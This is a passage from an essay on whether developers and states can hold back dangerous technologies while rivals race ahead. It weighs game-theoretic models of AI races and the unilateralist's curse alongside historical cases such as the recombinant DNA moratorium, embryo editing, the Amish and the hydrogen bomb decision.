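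How sure you need to be that the rival will hold back too depends on how much you fear losing. If the rival's victory is worth only 0.2 and the shared outcome 0.6, you need to be 84 percent sure. If the shared outcome is always halfway between the two victories, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the rival's victory is worth less than about 0.11, which is hardly better than extinction. Some people might rate a permanent dictatorship that low. Carlsmith thinks that people concerned with AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit that restraint could help authoritarian states, and that this might matter a great deal.

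The philosophy teacher's post uses a simpler game, in which nothing changes if neither side builds. Suppose a catastrophe is *k* times as bad as winning is good. If the rival holds back, building is the better choice only when the probability of catastrophe is below 1/(1 + *k*). If the two are equally large, the threshold is 50 percent, roughly where Ash put it. If *k* is nine, the threshold is 10 percent. A commenter on the same post pointed out that *k* could be small, because a leader might expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age. If winning were nine times as good as a catastrophe is bad, building would be better than holding back at any risk below 90 percent.

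Suppose a rival has the same values as you, from its own side, but thinks the chance of extinction is zero. It then values rushing alone at 1, mutual restraint and a mutual race at 0.75 each, and holding back alone at 0.5, so it will rush whether or not you do. It also sees no gain in an agreement, because it values mutual restraint no more than a mutual race, and an agreement would postpone the benefits. Promising to hold back won't persuade such a rival, but evidence of the danger might, since the disagreement is about the facts.

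Rushing is not always the best reply, even to a rival who is certain to rush. In the table, your project replaces the rival's if you win. Suppose instead that both systems get built, that either could cause extinction, and that their failures are independent. Humanity then survives with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the world order that follows is worth 0.75 on average, rushing is worth 0.15 to you, less than the 0.20 from holding back. Rushing is worse in this case because it adds a second risk of extinction to the rival's. Anyone who argues from careless rivals should therefore explain how building the technology would stop the rival from building it too.

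### When one side is ahead

Real rivals are seldom evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the benefit of winning, the harm from losing control and how certain they are that superintelligence is possible. If the harm is great enough, both states pause. If the harm is small and the states are nearly even, both race. In some cases between these, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

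In another region, which the paper calls "subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader fears a catastrophe and is likely to win even if it pauses, while the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking and does not fear catastrophe enough to stop. Critics of unilateral restraint describe this situation, but in the model pausing is still the leader's best choice. Safety work slows the leader down, but it can accept the delay if its lead is large enough.

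Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller prize for winning and moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can win both make a mutual pause easier to sustain. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence. The researchers also believe that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, but most of their evidence comes from experts and opinion polls. Governments may not share their voters' fears, and voters in rival countries may have different ones.

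*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) suggests that being careful may depend partly on being ahead. In the experiment, 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and brought a larger immediate reward. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

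Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. Their general attitude to risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found these two patterns in analyses they had not planned in advance, and the effect of position was statistically significant in only some of those analyses. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. That ought to make real developers' governments more interested in each other's safety.

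These results weaken premise 3, because the company that would do it better today may cut corners once it falls behind. They also fit the claim that when one company races, others race too. But they pose a problem for anyone who wants a careful leader to stop altogether, because stopping would put it behind, where players took more risks.

### Spending a lead or dropping out

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of unilateral restraint that proponents of the careless-rivals argument tend to treat as one. A developer can use up its lead, which he calls "burning" it, by slowing down while it remains ahead, or it can drop out of the race and let others pass. A company that is six months ahead and spends four months on safety tests still finishes first. The argument therefore counts only against dropping out, and someone who accepts all three of its premises could support burning a lead, because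 the careful developer still builds the technology.

A company that uses its lead to slow down gains only as much time as the lead lasts, and if every developer hurries to build a lead for later use, none may gain much of one. The company also needs to know how far ahead it is. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress could slow if the leader stopped contributing to the field, but AI that helps with research could shorten both times.

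Dropping out needs a different justification. A company might drop out because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will, a reason close to Williams's. It might also hope to relieve some of the pressure on others, or want to follow the policy it would like everyone in its position to follow. It can still do safety research and give the results away.

In the example with the two countries, holding back while the rival rushes is worth 0.20, and rushing is worth 0.35. For dropping out to be as good as rushing, the free research would have to cut the rival's risk of causing extinction from 60 percent to 30 percent. This seems unlikely if the rival does not believe in the danger and ignores the research, but more plausible if the rival is worried and short of researchers.

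### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that even actors who all want what is best for everyone, not just for themselves, can do something harmful too often. Each estimates for itself whether an action would do more good than harm. If any of them can carry out the action alone, the most optimistic one in effect decides, and that actor is the most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

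If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With five actors and a 10 percent chance each, it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With ten actors it is 65 percent.

Under the formula, one actor's restraint has a limited effect. If one of the five resolves never to go ahead, there is still a 34 percent chance that another will. To that extent the curse supports premise 1, since with enough actors somebody will probably build the technology. But it also gives each actor a reason to doubt premise 3. A developer that alone thinks it should go ahead may be careful and better informed, or it may be mistaken.

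The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a choice of this kind. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues note that he later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

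Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence, or each can require a stronger case for acting than they would if nobody else could act. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. If the typical error in an estimate is 1, the threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. Actors can also let the group decide. If the five in the earlier example take a majority vote, the group wrongly goes ahead only when at least three make the same mistake, and the chance of this is just under 1 percent, down from 41 percent when each can act alone.

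That improvement depends on the errors being independent. AI developers read the same papers, hire from one another and want the same products to succeed, so they might all be wrong at the same time. A vote among them would then offer much less protection.

A company can defer to the group's judgement without joining a race just because most other companies are racing. If one developer declines to build, the rest still can, so it is not imposing its judgement on them. But when a plan needs everyone's agreement, a single party can block it. If each of five states can veto a good treaty and has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly doing so, the treaty has a 41 percent chance of being vetoed. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as cases of the unilateralist's curse.

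People who act alone have also done much good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that such successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that people in the past deferred too much to authority for other reasons, so the unilateralist's curse may have moved them closer to the right balance. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues the opposite and notes that people mention the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting. But a good average record is not enough for a technology whose failures could be irreversible, because one failure could outweigh the successes.

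It also matters who belongs to the group. Bostrom and colleagues consider a vote among everyone able to go ahead, and note that it may leave out people who could have developed the ability but decided long ago that doing so was a bad idea. A company that had left the AI race because it thought it too dangerous would have no vote, and the remaining companies would be those that had disagreed.

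## Whether useful technologies have been held back

The argument from careless rivals starts from the premise that someone will build the technology anyway. If that is true of every useful technology, restraint can change who builds it and when, but not whether it is built.

### The completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Research priorities affect the order and timing in which technologies arrive. But a neglected technology becomes easier to develop as instruments and knowledge improve, until producing it takes very little effort.

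Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues. Joy's relinquishment would be an example of the second if it lasted forever.

No one can observe "for ever", however, so it is hard to say what evidence would refute the conjecture. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that somebody builds a forbidden technology. The ban then has an even chance of lasting 34 years and will almost certainly fail within a few centuries. But if the ban grew stronger and the yearly risk halved each year, the chance that anyone would ever build the technology would be only about 4 percent. The conjecture therefore depends on whether forbidden technologies become easier to build faster than bans become harder to evade.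 Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that technological ends have generally become easier to achieve, and for more people.

Sandberg grants that the conjecture is false if taken literally, since there are far more possible machines than anyone will ever have the resources to build. He thinks the interesting question is whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability it needed or wanted. A civilisation that could build something but chooses not to still has the ability, so restraint is not evidence against this version. Bostrom points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

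The conjecture doesn't specify dates either. Bostrom and Carlsmith calculated delays for AI that mostly run from months to a decade or two, and a technology can arrive that much later without contradicting the conjecture.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses. They wrote it for their company, Mechanize, which wants to automate all work. As evidence they cite inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. These examples suggest that an invention many people want seldom depends on one inventor. But nobody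 was trying to avoid aluminium, so they are weaker evidence about inventions that people do try to avoid.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) replies that societies sometimes leave a technology unused even when they have what it requires. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Drago also calls the claim unfalsifiable, since a believer can say that any missing technology will come later or never offered a decisive advantage.

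Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They set nuclear power aside because coal and gas could replace it, and human cloning because any competitive benefit would take decades to appear. Both exceptions are reasonable, but they leave few cases that could count against the claim. A counterexample would have to be a technology that had no good substitute and offered a large, fast payoff, but that people able to develop it left alone for decades.

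Many attempts to stop useful technologies from spreading have failed. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that the bans did not meaningfully slow the spread of British technology. Britain was using the machines itself and wanted to keep them from its competitors, so this is good evidence that denying a useful technology to others is hard, but much weaker evidence about whether people can decline one themselves.

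### Maas's list of untaken paths

Matthijs Maas has made the broadest search for cases where people declined, or at least delayed, useful technologies. The list includes about 160 candidates, though Maas warns that many need much more investigation.

In Verfassungsblog, Maas sorts a sample of delayed and abandoned technologies by cause. Some delays came from mistakes, as when English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Others came from a ruler's policy, such as the Tokugawa shoguns' limits on firearms in Japan. Research on neural networks, the basis of modern AI, may have lost decades because early funding and hardware favoured a different approach. People also dropped projects they had planned or started. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet, and governments abandoned most of the 31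 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun.

Many of these cases fail the test for restraint, so they are little evidence of whether people can resist something they want. The investors who avoided sawmills feared a law that did not exist and had made no judgement about sawmills. The people who funded other kinds of AI presumably expected them to work better. Such cases still belong on Maas's list because Maas is looking for anything that can stop a technology. A government that wanted to slow one down could redirect funding on purpose.

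Maas suspects that the list is too short. Rejected proposals may leave little or no record, so they are easier to forget than weapons that were built. The same gap exists for AI. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which draws on a public database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, notes that researchers have paid little attention to systems that are never deployed.

Others suspect the list is too long. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Some readers have objected that batteries couldn't compete with petrol engines. The explanations overlap, since people thought of electric cars as women's cars partly because they made only short journeys. Still, a much better battery would probably have sold more electric cars than a change in attitudes.

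Historians have also found that some famous examples of restraint are weaker than they seemed. Villagers in Tokugawa Japan kept many guns, largely to protect their crops from animals. Sandberg finds little evidence that the Ottoman Empire ever banned all printing, and suggests that Europeans may have favoured the story because it explained why the empire seemed backward.

AI Impacts has studied fewer cases, but in more detail. One is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out whether a vaccine works. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Ethical objections that review boards enforce were the main reason nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

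The group's biggest doubt is whether the vaccine makers were tempted to move faster. Faster vaccines would have greatly benefited the world, but it is unclear whether Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by finishing a month sooner. A company gives up little when most of the benefit would have gone to other people.

Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they are more likely to hold if the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, if few people want it, and if one body can both impose the ban and enforce it. Bans on human reproductive cloning seem to have worked because of low demand. Governments have had far less success banning recreational drugs, which many people want and small laboratories can make. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. He also finds that stopping research is easier than stopping use, because scientists usually work openly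 and depend on grants and the good opinion of their colleagues.

### Recombinant DNA

The best-known example of scientists holding back a useful technology comes from the 1970s, when molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching her on a summer course, feared that the bacteria could spread a cancer-causing gene among people. He contacted Berg and insisted that the experiment stop. Mertz gave it up. Berg saw no real danger at first, but later agreed to hold off.

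Others continued similar work. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how John Morrow, another of Berg's students, joined Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer in 1973 to copy frog genes in bacteria. Their success increased fears about the technique and made it look commercially valuable.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that waiting would delay worthwhile research. Cohen and Boyer signed, although they had as much to gain from the technique as anyone.

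According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every scientist observed the moratorium. It lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) recommended matching the strictness of containment to the estimated risk, starting with high standards and changing them as people learned more. They still advised postponing a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes.

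The scientists at Asilomar also realised that they could engineer bacteria that would hardly survive outside a laboratory. In July 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that required such bacteria for some experiments. It expected only about one in 100 million of them to survive in the environment. The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, since it funded the vast majority of the research. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and by late 1978 the NIH had begun to relax the rules.

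This case passes the test because the scientists could have continued, wanted the results, and stopped anyway. Their motives were mixed, but self-interested restraint still counts. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's explanation that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". They also used the time well, because the weakened bacteria made it safer to continue.

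In 1974, nobody had good evidence of whether the danger was large or small, and it was worth pausing for a few months to get some. The pause may seem unnecessary now that the danger is known to have been small, and some scientists thought so at the time. James Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* lists him among those at Asilomar who opposed the pause.

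Keeping people to the rules became harder once there was money to be made. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. In early 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. According to Yi, they discovered the breach in February, kept working with the copies for several weeks, and eventually destroyed them.

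Boyer's new company, Genentech, got around the rules by building an artificial insulin gene, which the guidelines did not cover. Copying the natural human gene would have required the most secure type of laboratory. The guidelines mainly addressed the danger that natural DNA might carry unknown viruses. The artificial gene did not have that problem, so the rules had led the company to a safer method.

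Later critics have objected more to what the scientists left out than to the pause itself. At the opening session of the Asilomar meeting, the biologist David Baltimore excluded both the genetic engineering of humans and military uses from discussion. Leaving out military uses was a serious omission, since the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but did not.

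Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, shows that people had been debating these larger questions for years. From the late 1950s, the geneticist Hermann Muller publicly proposed copying outstanding people by cloning, and German critics in the 1960s connected such ideas with Nazi eugenics. Asilomar narrowed this debate to laboratory safety. *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the meeting as scientists like to remember it a "mythic construct" and a poor guide for decisions about gene editing.

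The narrow agenda may also be why the meeting worked. One of its four non-scientific participants, who brought many of the leaders together again 25 years later, recalls in an article on the Genetic Literacy Project's site that they agreed Asilomar succeeded only because the organisers had limited it to safety. That is plausible, because experts can make progress in a few days on how well a bacterium survives in a drain, but hardly on whether parents should design their children. The scientists showed that they could wait until a technique was safe, but they did not address whether a safe technique should be used.

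### Editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing raises both problems, because it changes an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that the resulting child can pass on. It became much more practical after 2012, when scientists developed CRISPR, a cheap and fairly easy way to cut DNA at a chosen place. In April 2015 a team in Guangzhou reported editing human embryos that could not have developed into babies.

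That December, the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers supported further laboratory research but concluded that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. The requirement for broad agreement covered the kind of question that Asilomar had excluded.

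The restraint held for less than three years. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already stop a father from passing the virus on, so the twins faced the risks of editing for very little benefit. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

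A single scientist with fairly ordinary equipment did what most of his field thought wrong, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Several American scientists knew of his plans, and some urged him to stop, but none prevented him.

Few people tried to follow him. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, and Russia's health ministry said this was premature. The same year, eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium of perhaps five years on clinical use, after which each country could decide for itself. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues reviewed the policies of 96 countries and found that 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly permitted it. In May 2025 three organisations of gene and cell therapy specialists asked for a ten-year moratorium.

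It is less clear how much anyone gave up by holding back heritable editing. Couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing also remained dangerous. In 2020 researchers found that cutting an embryo's DNA could make it lose large pieces of a chromosome or a whole one. Most fertility clinics therefore had no safe product to hold back and few customers who needed one. For now, heritable editing only partly passes the test.

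Investors have since become more interested. In 2025 the San Francisco company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Its backers included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Another American start-up, Manhattan Genomics, also set out to prevent inherited disease by editing embryos. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had looked into working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Preventive said it would go ahead only if its research showed that editing was safe, a commitment that meets the first of the summit's conditions but not the second.

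Harris cites the limits on germ-line editing as a precedent for the coordination he now wants between the United States and China on AI. Scientists from the two countries did coordinate through the 2015 summit, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-hosted, but their governments mostly acted separately. China's health ministry prohibited fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos in 2003, long before CRISPR, and China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021, in response to He's experiment. Since 2015, the US Congress has attached a provision to its spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. No treaty commits either country to keep its rules, and neither inspects the other's clinics. The two governments arrived at similar policies, which is easier when neither expects to lose much by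 them.

### The Amish

The Amish give up some technologies that nearly all of their neighbours find useful, but they do not reject technology in general. They are Christians of Swiss and Alsatian origin who number about 400,000, and most live in the rural United States. Each congregation of perhaps twenty to forty families follows its own code, the *Ordnung*, which members reaffirm twice a year before communion. When a new technology appears, a few members often start using it while the others watch how it affects family and church life. The congregation may then accept, limit or forbid it.

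Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home in the early twentieth century. Church leaders worried about gossip and about calls replacing visits, and around 1910 they banned telephones from the home. They later allowed neighbours to share one in a small shed outdoors, where people could call a doctor or a customer but were less likely to chat.

Most congregations apply similar reasoning to cars. Members may hire a driver but may not own a car, because people who can easily drive away may come to depend less on their neighbours. Many farmers run machinery from an engine in the barn but use horses in the fields, which keeps farms small. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill describes such arrangements as the results of negotiation with modern life. They can change. When dairies began to insist on refrigerated milk, many congregations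 accepted cooling tanks as long as they ran on diesel engines rather than public electricity.

The Amish are the clearest case of restraint chosen for the sake of a way of life. They can afford cars and see every day how useful cars are, but they have mostly refused to own them for about a century. They also try a technology on a small scale and decide whether to accept it before everyone depends on it, a procedure Collingridge might have liked.

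Amish restraint is only partly voluntary, because leaving can be hard. Young people choose whether to be baptised, usually around the age of twenty, and well over four in five join. Those who leave before baptism can normally stay in touch with their families, but the church may shun anyone who breaks its rules, the *Ordnung*, after baptism. Following the *Ordnung* for fear of losing one's family is a different kind of restraint from following it out of belief. Amish children also leave school at about fourteen, which limits what they could do outside the community. The US Supreme Court allowed this in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), though Justice William Douglas objected that the courts should hear from the children as well as their parents.

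The Amish also depend on the society around them. They are pacifists, and the United States protects them from the kind of conquest in Schmachtenberger's story about the plough. They have done well under that protection, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years. They use modern hospitals and hire outsiders to drive them. Outsiders invent the technologies the Amish consider, and often discover the dangers first.

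Their method works for harms that fall mainly on the people who use a technology. A congregation that refuses cars can protect much of its way of life even if the rest of the country drives, but refusal would not protect it from an engineered plague or an AI system that somebody else had lost control of.

### Finding better cases

The cases that most clearly pass the test are either small or brief. The Amish have held out for a long time but are a small minority, and the biologists' worldwide moratorium lasted only seven months. Neither case comes close to refuting the completion conjecture, but the moratorium does refute the claim that scientists can't stop worthwhile research even for a while.

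Historians could learn more from Maas's list by taking a random sample and checking who made the decision in each case and what they expected to gain. If they checked thirty cases and found no real restraint, they could be fairly confident that fewer than one in ten cases on the whole list involved it. Even a few good cases would show that restraint happens, but not how often. To estimate that, someone would have to start with technologies that experts at some past date thought both feasible and profitable, and then trace what happened to all of them, because a list of technologies that nobody went ahead with leaves out most of the cases where restraint failed.

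Embryo editing may provide a better test within a few decades. Suppose it becomes safe and can protect children from common illnesses such as heart disease much better than choosing among a couple's embryos can. Many parents would then want it, and a clinic could make a lot of money. If nearly every country still refused to allow it twenty years later, and few parents travelled to the countries that did, it would be hard to explain this by low demand or poor technology. If instead clinics opened in the first country to allow it, and other countries then allowed it to keep their patients, the earlier restraint would look more like waiting for the technology to work.

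## States that held back while rivals did not

Weapons are the hardest test of More's claim that relinquishing a technology alone means disarming alone, because a country that refuses a weapon could lose a war. A country that bans embryo editing while its neighbours allow it may lose some patients to them. Three cases of restraint over weapons come up often. The United States debated whether to forgo the hydrogen bomb, and later gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. Japan, according to a popular account, gave up guns for more than two centuries.

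### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse. Deuterium is cheap and designers can keep adding more, so the explosion has no natural upper limit. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. That August the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, which surprised most American officials. Some scientists and politicians thought the United States should respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, or "Super".

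The General Advisory Committee, which advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, met under J. Robert Oppenheimer on 29 and 30 October 1949. The eight members present thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all eight advised against it (General Advisory Committee, 1949). They also recommended expanding the supply of material for atomic bombs and developing some of these bombs for battlefield use, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

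The members disagreed about how firmly to refuse. Oppenheimer and five others wrote in a majority annex that the Super might become a weapon of genocide and "should never be produced". They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but thought an American programme would not deter it, and that atomic bombs would be about as effective as the Super in a reprisal. They hoped an American refusal would set an example that put some limits on "the totality of war". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who wrote the minority annex, wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

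The five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission also split, as they told President Truman in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Three opposed the weapon. One of them, Henry Smyth, argued that the government could reverse a refusal more easily than a programme running at full speed. The other two wanted to approach Moscow in secret about international controls and go ahead with the weapon if that failed. One of them, Gordon Dean, thought a public refusal would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and have "no good effect on the Kremlin".

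Truman sided with those who wanted to develop the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Secretary of State Dean Acheson could not see why American restraint would lead to Soviet restraint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that a Soviet monopoly on the weapon would be intolerable, and that an American refusal would not stop anyone else from building it. On 31 January 1950, Truman met his advisers for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could do it. When they nodded, he said, "we have no choice."

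### What waiting would have cost

Because Truman went ahead, nobody can observe what would have happened if he had refused. But the test dates give some idea of how close the race was.

| Date | Country | What it tested | Energy, in megatons of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | First full hydrogen device, too bulky to use as a weapon | 10 |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Bomb with some fusion fuel | 0.4 |
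| 1 March 1954 | United States | Hydrogen bomb that engineers could adapt for aircraft | 15 |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | First full hydrogen bomb | 1.6 |

Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners who had wanted to go ahead, thought the United States had started just in time, since the Soviet test of 1953 came less than a year after the first American one. But the Soviet bomb was not equivalent to the American device, because it used a large amount of fission fuel to ignite a small amount of fusion fuel, so its designers could not make it much bigger. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) therefore puts the real gap at three years. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, also rejected the idea that the United States had won narrowly, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025).

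Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, estimated in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what the United States would have lost by refusing to develop the weapon. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have continued to improve its atomic bombs, as Oppenheimer's committee had advised.

In York's "worst plausible" history, the Soviet Union still tests a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. But American scientists detect signs of fusion in the Soviet test of August 1953, and the government starts a crash programme. If the programme takes as long as the real one, the first American test comes in April 1956. York thought better computers and experience with smaller fusion experiments might bring it forward to as early as September 1955. The United States would have been at most about five months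 behind. Building a large number of weapons typically takes several years after a first test, so he thought a few months would hardly have mattered.

York thought a longer Soviet delay, until 1957 or 1958, was more likely, because the American tests had shown that a much better design was possible. In the meantime, the United States would have had a 0.5-megaton atomic bomb, slightly more powerful than the Soviet bomb of 1953. By then the United States had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union probably had little more than a hundred.

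Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind the 1953 bomb, wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen any American refusal as "a clever feint" or as stupidity, and would have exploited it either way. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes the passage. He also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's idea of an agreement. Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, but he was a 28-year-old theorist when Truman decided, and had no part in Stalin's decisions. The historian David Holloway, who has studied those decisions, also doubts that Stalin would have reciprocated. Amok Dispatch quotes Holloway's description of Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

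York and Sakharov disagree less than they seem to. They assume much the same about what Stalin would have tried to do, but disagree about whether he could have gained anything by it. York seems right that he could not, because even if Stalin had the first few hydrogen bombs, the United States could still have destroyed Soviet cities with atomic bombs. York did, however, have the advantage of knowing how the tests had gone.

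### Did the American decision speed up the Soviet one?

Russian archival records suggest that the United States had some influence on the timing of the Soviet hydrogen bomb program. Soviet physicists had studied fusion weapons since 1945. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the Russian weapons physicist Goncharov, recounts that the spy Klaus Fuchs passed on a detailed description of American ideas for the Super in March 1948. Soviet leaders took this as proof of an intensive American effort, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, and added a second team of theorists, which included Sakharov.

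York notes that the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, had never had a very high priority in the United States before 1950. The Americans were therefore fairly restrained for several years, if only because they were busy with other things, but their rivals believed the opposite and so could not follow their example. The majority on Oppenheimer's committee wanted a public statement partly for this reason, though Stalin would still have had to believe it.

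By mid-1949 Soviet officials had recommendations for a larger programme. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, found that the leadership put off new decisions until Truman's announcement. A committee took up the matter within four days, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered the construction of a one-megaton bomb. Truman's announcement probably hastened the order, which fits the argument that racing makes opponents race. But it is hard to believe that the order would never have come without it, because Soviet physicists already had a promising design and had just finished the atomic bomb, which had occupied most of them.

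News of an American test in March 1954 also helped the Soviet physicists by convincing them that an efficient design existed. By then they had given up on one design and found that another could not produce a really large explosion. Within weeks of the news, they worked out how to use radiation from an atomic bomb to compress the fusion fuel. This supports York's belief that they would have taken longer on their own, though they had begun looking for a two-stage design before the first American test.

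The United States went first but did not stay ahead for long. Goncharov concludes that by 1955 the Soviet Union had caught up and was ahead in some respects. For example, it was the first country to drop a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft.

Bundy raised the best objection to York, whose argument he found persuasive "technically, but not politically." A president who had refused the weapon and then had to announce a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage, whatever the size of the American stockpile. Bundy thought Truman was right, given the choice in front of him, but regretted that nobody had offered him another, such as an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. (The two countries did agree to stop testing in the atmosphere in 1963.)

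York's argument also supports a milder position than the majority annex's "never." In his alternative history, the United States watches its rival and builds the weapon only once the rival comes close. In Carlsmith's terms, it burns a lead but does not drop out. York didn't expect the United States to keep to "never" after 1953. He put the chance of a lasting agreement to avoid the weapon at much less than even, but thought that chance was worth a small risk. That seems reasonable if the risk really was small.

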